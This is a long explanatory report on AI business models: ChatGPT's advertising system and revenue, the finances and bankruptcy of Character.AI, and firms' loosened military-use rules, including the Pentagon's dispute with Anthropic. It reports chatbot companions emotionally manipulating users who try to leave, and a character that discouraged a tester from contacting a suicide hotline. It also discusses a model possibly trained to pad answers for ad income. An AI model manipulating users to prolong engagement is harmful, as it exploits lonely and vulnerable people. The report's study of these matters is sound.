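| February 9 | First ads appear in the United States |
| March 26 | OpenAI plans tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May 5 | Advertisers can buy ads online themselves and pay by the click |
| August 11 | OpenAI reports launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| August 31 | OpenAI reports a $1 billion run rate and ads in more than 40 countries |
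| September 16 | Test of ads that lead to a conversation with a sponsored agent |
| October 5 | New picture ads, shown while ChatGPT generates an image |
| October 21 | Expansion to 89 countries |

Reports disagree about the early revenue. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cited a Reuters report suggesting that the test had brought in more than $100 million in six weeks. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* describes the $100 million as an annualised rate, which is much more plausible. Earning $100 million in six weeks would have meant an annualised rate of nearly $870 million in March, when OpenAI was still working with a small group of advertisers.

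Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put its annualized ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The lower figure is a better guide to typical revenue because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Ads supplied about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 77% of Google's in 2001.

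OpenAI's target for 2030 is $100 billion in advertising revenue. Digiday calculated that the business would have to more than triple every year for four years to reach that from $1 billion. The target is about half of Meta's entire 2025 revenue and equals $83 a year for each of ChatGPT's current weekly users, compared with less than $2 at the pre-holiday rate.

Analysts have some reason to doubt advertisers' demand for ChatGPT ads. Several days before the August announcement, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they had seen no results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two outside ad-buying firms because it had more ad space than it could sell. But the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than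 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counts every advertiser that had run a campaign since February, including any that had stopped.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, pointed to OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 and took the speed of Altman's change of mind about advertising as a sign of financial pressure. That reading is reasonable, but the pressure came from OpenAI's own losses, months before investors cut their commitments.

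Companies with large profits and no need for venture capital have made similar choices. Microsoft has designed ads for its Copilot assistant, Google places ads in the AI-written summaries above its search results, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence*.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said that Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini assistant and that he was "a little bit surprised" OpenAI had moved so early, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for free and Go users*. A firm with Google's income can wait to see whether users accept ads in a rival's chatbot. Money therefore probably affected when OpenAI introduced ads more than whether it would.

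### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Advertisers write an ad, set a maximum bid and supply "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where the ad might be relevant. The hints guide the matching but do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what happens when someone sends a message:

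1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break a rule, repeat another ad or have used up their budget.
4. An auction much like Google's early ones picks the winner and sets the price.
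5. A final check drops an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

The model that writes the answer is not involved in any of this. The ad system also runs on separate code, so a fault in it does not delay the answer.

Step 2 can use more than the current conversation. From the first test, OpenAI matched ads to users' past chats and to the ads they had clicked on or hidden, unless they turned this off. This is behavioural advertising, which Google openly introduced only in 2009, years after it began selling ads. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company also offered custom audiences by August. Facebook gave the same name to its tool for matching customer lists.

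### Ads below an answer and ads inside it

A paid recommendation in the middle of otherwise helpful advice is harder to ignore than a labelled ad box. OpenAI considered this kind of ad in late 2025, according to Growl's *ChatGPT ads are coming*, which relays a report by The Information. If a user asked about mascara, for example, ChatGPT might have mentioned the cosmetics chain Sephora. OpenAI has not introduced such ads in ChatGPT.

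Computer scientists have worked out several ways to sell ads in chatbot answers. In some, advertisers bid repeatedly to influence the next few words as the model writes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, object that this slows the answer and that the model may invent facts about the product. They also cite a 2024 study by Zelch and colleagues, which found that people can have difficulty recognising ads blended into a model's answer.

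Xu and colleagues, one of whom works for the Chinese retailer Alibaba, propose a compromise. The model first writes an answer without ads. The platform then looks for gaps between passages where it could insert a finished, labelled ad without changing any of the surrounding words. Advertisers never see the conversation. They bid in advance on broad categories, or "genres", such as hotels or airlines, and the platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap:

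estimated value of a gap = sum of (bid for each genre × chance that the genre fits the gap)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a trip to New York, and its answer has a gap for an ad after the paragraph on where to stay. The platform puts the chance that the user is thinking about hotels at 80% and about airlines at 10%. A hotel chain bids 10 cents for hotels and 1 cent for airlines, so the gap is worth 8.1 cents to it. An airline bids 2 cents for hotels and 12 cents for airlines, so the gap is worth 2.8 cents to it. The hotel chain wins and, if this is the only gap for sale, pays the 2.8 cents that the gap was worth to the airline. After a paragraph about flights, the airline would probably win.

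The auction is fast enough to be practical. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps, it took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. Estimating the fit is harder. The best AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people.

Keeping the ad system separate from the answering system removes the most direct way for an advertiser to change an answer. It would not stop a company from training the answering model to increase advertising income. A model trained that way might learn to add a paragraph about hotels to every travel answer because hotel ads pay well, without any advertiser changing the text. OpenAI promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user, which rules out such training, but outsiders cannot inspect the training.

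OpenAI is already testing another route to persuasion, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. ChatGPT's own answer stays independent, but a user who clicks on an ad can then talk to a Sponsored Agent, a chatbot that works for the seller.

### Do people notice or mind?

The evidence on users is still thin. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qin and colleagues attached an advertising label to a product that people had explicitly asked for. The label reduced their trust in the AI because it made the AI seem less neutral. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if ads were introduced. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and only two found ads in chatbot answers acceptable. That sample is tiny, and people often tolerate ads that they object to in surveys.

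Users may therefore trust a company less when it labels its ads than when it hides them, as long as nobody notices the hidden ones. A firm that judged its ads only by users' complaints and trust scores would have a reason to make them less obvious. OpenAI cited measures of this kind in March, when it reported that its ads had no effect on trust and that few people were dismissing them. ChatGPT's ads carry labels, so the results are somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI did not publish the underlying figures.

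American policy limits how far a company could go in disguising ads. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. None of the studies above measured how often an ad in a chatbot's answer changes what people buy, which regulators would want to know.

### When longer conversations pay

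The incentive to keep people talking depends on a simple comparison:

profit from an extra message = chance that it carries an ad × income per ad − computing cost

Suppose users send 1,000 messages and see 50 ads, for which advertisers pay $60 per thousand. The ads bring in $3, so if the computing costs $1, the company makes $2. Without the ads, it would lose $1 on those messages, whether users paid nothing or paid a flat fee regardless of use. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

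| Case | Ads per 1,000 messages | Price per 1,000 ads | Ad income | Computing cost | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ads | 0 | – | $0 | $1 | −$1.00 |
| Ads at a high price | 50 | $60 | $3.00 | $1 | +$2.00 |
| Ads at a low price | 50 | $15 | $0.75 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| Twice as many ads at a low price | 100 | $15 | $1.50 | $1 | +$0.50 |
| High price, costlier model | 50 | $60 | $3.00 | $5 | −$2.00 |

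The price per thousand views depends on the share of viewers who click. OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $3 a click, ads would earn $60 per thousand views if 2% of viewers clicked and $15 if only 0.5% did.

This makes a chatbot different from Facebook, where showing one more post costs very little and almost any extra time users spend is profitable. A chatbot company loses money on extra messages if its ads sell cheaply or its model is expensive to run. If a bust led advertisers to cut their budgets, the company could lose its incentive to prolong conversations, though it might respond by showing more ads per message, as in the fourth row. Cheaper computing would strengthen that incentive. If a glut of chips halved the computing cost, the 25-cent loss in the third row would become a 25-cent gain.

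The calculation also assumes that the company can sell the extra ad space. OpenAI had unsold space in November, so another message may have been worth less to it than the average. The company also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, including mental health. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about loneliness late into the night therefore costs OpenAI money and brings in little or nothing at the time. But the same person may ask about mattresses the next day, and if personalisation is on, the earlier conversation could help OpenAI choose the ad.

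A company can also show users more ads without keeping them in the chatbot longer. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that in October OpenAI was testing a format that appears while users wait between prompts. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows such ads during image generation.

### What OpenAI promised

In January OpenAI published five principles for its ads. Three of them restrict what it can do:

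- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

Under OpenAI's privacy promise, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, but OpenAI can still use a person's chats to decide which ads to show them.

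Revenue pressure most directly threatens the promise about time spent, because breaking it could be profitable and would be hard to detect from outside. OpenAI did not repeat that sentence when it described its principles again in February. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), published in May, and the August announcement also restated the promises about answers and privacy without mentioning time. The omission is only weak evidence, because the company has not withdrawn the promise and a short announcement cannot repeat everything.

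OpenAI also wrote in the January announcement that it would "prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue", but that December Greg Brockman asked staff to put near-term revenue first.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as it began testing ads, accepted in a New York Times essay that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles. She worried that later ones might not, because an advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that ads based on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

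Tech Rundown, a newsletter, sees OpenAI's purchase of Statsig for more than $1 billion in September 2025 as a warning sign. Statsig makes software for comparing versions of a product, modeled on the internal tools Facebook used to find out how many ads it could put in the News Feed before people left. The purchase gave OpenAI the means to do the same. But software companies test almost everything this way, so owning the tools is weak evidence of how OpenAI uses them.

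So far, events have only partly matched Hitzig's prediction. Within eight months OpenAI had added custom audiences, sponsored agents and ads shown while users wait, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users. But the ads remained outside ChatGPT's answers, and people under 18 and subscribers to the more expensive plans still did not see them.

### Who gains from free access

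OpenAI's main defence of ads is that they fund access for people who cannot afford a subscription. Altman made this argument in February after Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials. He called the commercials "dishonest" and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people used Claude in the whole United States.

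The arithmetic gives him some support. Ad income of $2 billion a year is about $1.67 for each weekly user. At the illustrative cost of $1 per thousand messages, that would pay for between four and five messages a day, but not for training new models or building data centres. OpenAI also lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

Ji and colleagues show that, in theory, ads can widen access and still harm other users. In their model, a single company offers plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price to users who differ in how much they value quality. Ads reduce the value of the service to users, because sponsorship makes answers less useful or less believable and people hold back information that an advertiser might exploit. But better answers also make the ads more valuable, so the company may give useful service to people it would otherwise have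 ignored.

Those people gain, but subscribers to the ad-free plan can lose even though their service does not change. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $20 a month. A middle plan is worth $12 to them and costs $5, so it would leave them $7 better off than having no plan. The company can therefore charge them at most $13 for the ad-free plan before they switch. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $9 and its price stays the same, it would leave them only $4 better off, and the company can charge up to $16 for the ad-free plan.

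A moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit. A ban removes the money that pays for service to the poorest users, while unlimited ads make the cheaper plans so bad that everyone else pays more. In the model, cheaper computing could also lead to fewer ads. If costs fell far enough, total advertising revenue could still rise, because better answers would make the remaining ads more valuable. The pressure to show more ads after a bust that left chips cheap could therefore be weaker than pessimists assume.

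The model leaves out competition. People who dislike ads in ChatGPT can switch to an assistant without them, which limits how much OpenAI can raise its prices or degrade its cheaper plans. If a bust eliminated those rivals, OpenAI would be more like the company in the model.

### Firms that refused

Anthropic ran commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. Anthropic gave up little revenue by refusing ads, because it had a much smaller audience than OpenAI to sell to advertisers. But it has also made the absence of ads a selling point, so it would lose more than OpenAI did by changing its mind.

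Perplexity, an AI search company, is some evidence against the pessimistic argument. It began testing ads in 2024, before OpenAI, and later dropped them because it feared they would make people doubt its answers. It gave up this revenue even though it depended on investors and had no profitable parent. But it could still raise capital then, and it might not have made the same choice with only a few months of cash left.

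In 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI already withholds ads from accounts it believes belong to people under 18, based on the age they give and on software that estimates their age. The bill would therefore change little at OpenAI for now, but it would stop the company from dropping the rule if it needed the revenue.

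## AI companions and the cost of keeping them running

People use AI companions heavily, but few of them pay. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may need two or three replies, while someone talking to a simulated friend may chat all evening, and the company pays for the computing behind every reply. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and had to explain to a court how it had made and lost its money.

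Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. Users chat with characters that they or other users have created, such as a video game hero or an imaginary boyfriend. In March 2023, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

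In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). Google licensed the company's technology and hired its founders and dozens of their colleagues, but did not buy the company. Character.AI still had its users and its computing bills, but had lost many of the people who built its models.

### Two hours a day at a loss

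Colin Adams, who became chief executive shortly before the bankruptcy, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media. The averages for 2026 cover January to August.

| Monthly amount | Earlier | 2026 |
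| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Computing | $13.8 million (2024), $10 million (2025) | $7.0 million (average) |
| Salaries and benefits | – | $2.5 million (average) |
| Operating loss | – | $8 million to $9 million (August) |

Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about two hours a day on it. In August it earned about 44 cents per monthly user but spent about 58 cents on computing alone. It had about 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of users, if they all paid the standard $9.99 a month.

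At August's rate, advertising brought in about $2.50 a year per monthly user, more than the roughly $1.67 OpenAI was earning per weekly user before the holiday season. But it covered little more than a third of the computing bill. Some of that bill was probably for training, the cost of which does not grow with each message. Even so, an extra hour of conversation with a non-paying user probably lost the company money.

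Lawsuits worsened Character.AI's finances, but the company would have lost money without them. Monthly revenue of $5.3 million and a monthly loss of about $8.5 million imply costs of roughly $13.8 million a month. After computing and pay, about $4.3 million of that is left for everything else, including lawyers and marketing. Even if all of the remainder had been legal costs, removing it would still have left a loss of about $4 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) summarises filings in which the company likewise said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

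Other companion firms have tried to avoid this problem by charging more or spending less. Replika, which is much smaller than Character.AI, relies more on subscriptions and earns more per user, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. Chai reached about $40 million in annualised revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by running smaller models of its own. That is at most $4 per user a year, less than the $5.30 Character.AI was earning in August 2026, so any advantage Chai has must come from lower costs. These revenue figures don't show whether Replika or Chai makes a profit.

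### Features that hold users

A companion that remembers someone's job, family and past conversations is better company and harder to leave, because a rival's chatbot would start out knowing none of this. Users notice quickly when a companion loses its memory. In June 2024 one Character.AI user told 404 Media that her bots remembered only the last message or two and had become interchangeable, whereas she used to pick between distinct versions of the same video game character depending on which she felt like talking to.

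Some chatbots also message users first. In 2025 Meta was training chatbots to send a follow-up message to people who had recently talked to them, and to stop if the person did not reply. Such a message can be welcome, but it also gives the company a way to bring people back even when they don't want anything from the chatbot.

Companion firms can also charge for closeness. Replika has reserved romantic relationships for paying subscribers. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced animated companions, including one called Ani, who had a score for her affection toward the user. As in a video game, a higher score unlocked new behaviour, but here the reward was a character who seemed fonder of the user.

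In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a GPT model play a person chatting with six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 responses, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

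On five of the apps, roughly four in ten responses were manipulative. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, so a chatbot can have a personality without being manipulative. In experiments, De Freitas and his colleagues found that manipulative farewells led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. The baseline was low because most conversations end after an ordinary farewell.

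People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which rising use can end with users quitting. But the audit cannot show why the companions behaved this way. A developer may have rewarded longer conversations, or the model may have learned clingy farewells from the fiction and role-play in its training data.

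### What changed at Character.AI when money ran short

Character.AI held people's attention long before it sold advertising. In early 2024, its roughly 20 million monthly users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, according to Sacra. Its money then came mainly from investors. Many of its worst safety problems also appeared early. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a service that was popular with children from its earliest days and claimed to be safe for users aged 13 and over. Soon after the first lawsuit over a child's death was filed in October 2024, Harrison Dupré and her colleagues found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a suicide hotline.

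By summer 2025, Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Around the same time, it launched a social feed of AI-generated videos and began selling ads. It added in-app purchases in early 2026. It also stopped building its own large models, adapted open-weight models from other developers, and moved its work to cheaper chips. Its average monthly spending on computing fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2026.

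404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, published in 2026, describes hundreds of angry user posts about ads, tighter limits on free use, new content filters, age checks and the loss of favourite models. One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". The replacement model tended to narrate what a character was doing and seldom took part in the dialogue.

Some of this fits the pessimistic argument. A company short of money turned to advertising and used the video feed as a new way to hold attention. But it also rationed free conversations and made its characters less appealing, which would tend to reduce engagement. Its ads did not cover the cost of its computing, so it could not afford to let people talk as much as they wanted.

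The episode is hard to interpret for two reasons. Regulators and lawsuits, rather than a lack of money, led to the age checks and probably to many of the filters. Average use also may not have fallen, since Adams's figure of 120 minutes a day is well above the 75 minutes of early 2024. But he did not say when the company measured it, and the two averages may count different groups of users.

The shortage was also specific to Character.AI. Investors were putting record sums into AI in 2025 and 2026, but lawsuits and regulatory attention deterred them from funding the company, so its history is weak evidence about a general bust.

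### Companions from firms that can afford them

Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI do not need an AI companion to pay for itself. They can offer one cheaply or free because it keeps people using a larger product, such as a search engine or a messaging app. Character.AI had to recover its computing costs from its companion product alone.

A general bust could therefore close independent companion services without reducing the number of people who use companions. Large firms with other income could take over those users, and would have more data about them and more products to sell them. Meta's chatbots that message users first and xAI's Ani both came from firms that still had access to capital. Meta was very profitable, and xAI was raising billions of dollars when it launched Ani.

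### Loneliness, dependence and benefit

People who turn to AI companions are often lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that even brief chatbot use can reduce loneliness and may sometimes help prevent suicide. It also cites research on Replika, which found that users who became emotionally dependent often felt the chatbot had needs they had to meet.

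The paper reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each person to use ChatGPT daily through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, impersonal tasks or topics of their own choice, which made nine groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, gives the scales they used: 1 to 4 for loneliness, and 1 to 5 for emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers also measured how much people socialised with others.

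The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on open topics. The lower dependence does not fit the simple idea that intimate talk with a chatbot makes people depend on it.

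Across all nine groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial cannot establish that a company that increases use also increases loneliness. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but people largely decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Every group also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a companion that plays a lover, or objects when the user says goodnight, could have stronger effects in either direction.

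The researchers also analysed millions of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Average effects can therefore hide serious harm to a few people. Limits on free messages would also reach these heavy users first. Character.AI's cost-cutting may have helped some heavy users, though others would have felt it as a loss, and some could have paid for a subscription.

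### Lawsuits and laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Other families sued, and the companies settled several of the cases in January 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Pennsylvania also sued, because some characters had claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

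Before any verdict in the lawsuits against it, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025, and over several months it ended them altogether. The company had advertising to sell and a young audience, but it gave up part of that audience while losing money every month, the opposite of what one would expect from revenue pressure alone. It must have considered the threat of further lawsuits worse than the loss of those users.

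In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry imposes no penalties by itself, but it could lead to enforcement.

California went further with a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. At Character.AI's revenue in August 2026, one $1,000 award would equal a year's revenue from about 190 users.

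An earlier draft of the law would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and similar ways of encouraging use, but legislators removed that part. The final law makes some consequences of an engaging design more expensive for companies, while mostly leaving the design to them.

Lawsuits can restrain a loss-making firm before any judgment by driving away the investors it depends on, as they did at Character.AI. A large firm can pay larger damages and needs no new investors to keep a companion running, so it might accept risks that would put a smaller one out of business.

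### When a companion closes

When a companion company fails, its users can lose what feels like a relationship. Embodied, which made an $800 robot companion for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round. The robot depended on the company's online services, so parents had to explain to their children why a robot they saw as a friend would stop talking.

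Users can lose a companion even when the service keeps running. When Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, under pressure from Italy's privacy regulator, many users said their partner's personality had changed overnight, and some grieved. Replika later restored the old version for existing users. The case shows a difficulty with asking companies to correct unsafe designs, since a sudden correction can hurt the most attached users.

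Character.AI's customers faced both kinds of loss. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told them that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. They could export their data, but they could not continue their conversations with a record of old chats. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company did not treat its 163 million current and past users as creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app.

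Those users' conversations were also among the company's most valuable remaining assets. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million. It had been formed the day before Character.AI chose its offer to open the auction. A judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories objected to the sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

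Smirks and Pangs won the auction with more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stated that adult users would keep their characters and chats and that no minors' accounts would transfer. The court must still approve the sale and has set a hearing for December 7 and 8.

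The new owner has promised to maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards. It will take over a service that was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Without deeper cuts or more income, its losses would equal the platform's purchase price after about four months.

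## Loosened rules on military and adult use

A usage policy can keep a firm out of markets that its existing models could serve. Changing the policy takes no new chips and little engineering, so a firm short of money might try that first. Since 2024, AI firms have greatly relaxed their rules on military work, but most of the large ones have kept their bans on sexual content.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their military rules

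Three large developers loosened their rules within 13 months.

| Firm and date | Old rule | New rule | Firm's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No developing or using weapons, but no general ban on military use | Some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools, fits its mission |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | The same ban, with an exemption for US agencies and their contractors | American open models should support US security and stay ahead of China's |
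| Google, February 2025 | A list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons | No list, but a promise of human oversight and due diligence | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |

OpenAI's old wording was so broad that, read literally, it would have stopped a military hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise medical research. OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, so this looks at least partly like a correction. The change also opened the way to a large customer, the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI won contracts with the same maximum value a month later.

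Meta gives Llama away, so it earned no licence fees from its exemption. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. Meta therefore had a political reason to show that its models also served the United States.

Google had written its list in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify military targets, according to *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others*. The list ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. It still allowed Google to sell ordinary software to the military, so Google had less reason than OpenAI to call its old rule too broad.

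In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google says this oversight should follow principles of international law and human rights, but no longer presents them as a limit on what it will build. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

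Google's *Responsible AI* attributed the change to geopolitical competition. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. By then, Google's competitors had made similar changes.

A shortage of capital does not explain these changes. Google made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, 500 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Meta was also very profitable, and investors were eager to fund OpenAI. The firms may have hoped for much larger defence contracts later, but firms with plenty of capital can have that motive too.

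### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest case of an AI firm keeping a restriction even though doing so hurt the firm. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' positions, drawing on their emails and sworn statements.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for them were already looser than its commercial policy. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

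In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

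Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the military. In January he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its rules. Having to call would be a serious drawback during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company.

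On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

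Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

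### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but Lin found it undisputed that the company could not reach or change a model once the military had installed it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

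The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the second law. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had considered the same fear and found no evidence for it. Katsas gave much more weight to the defence secretary's judgment than Lin did.

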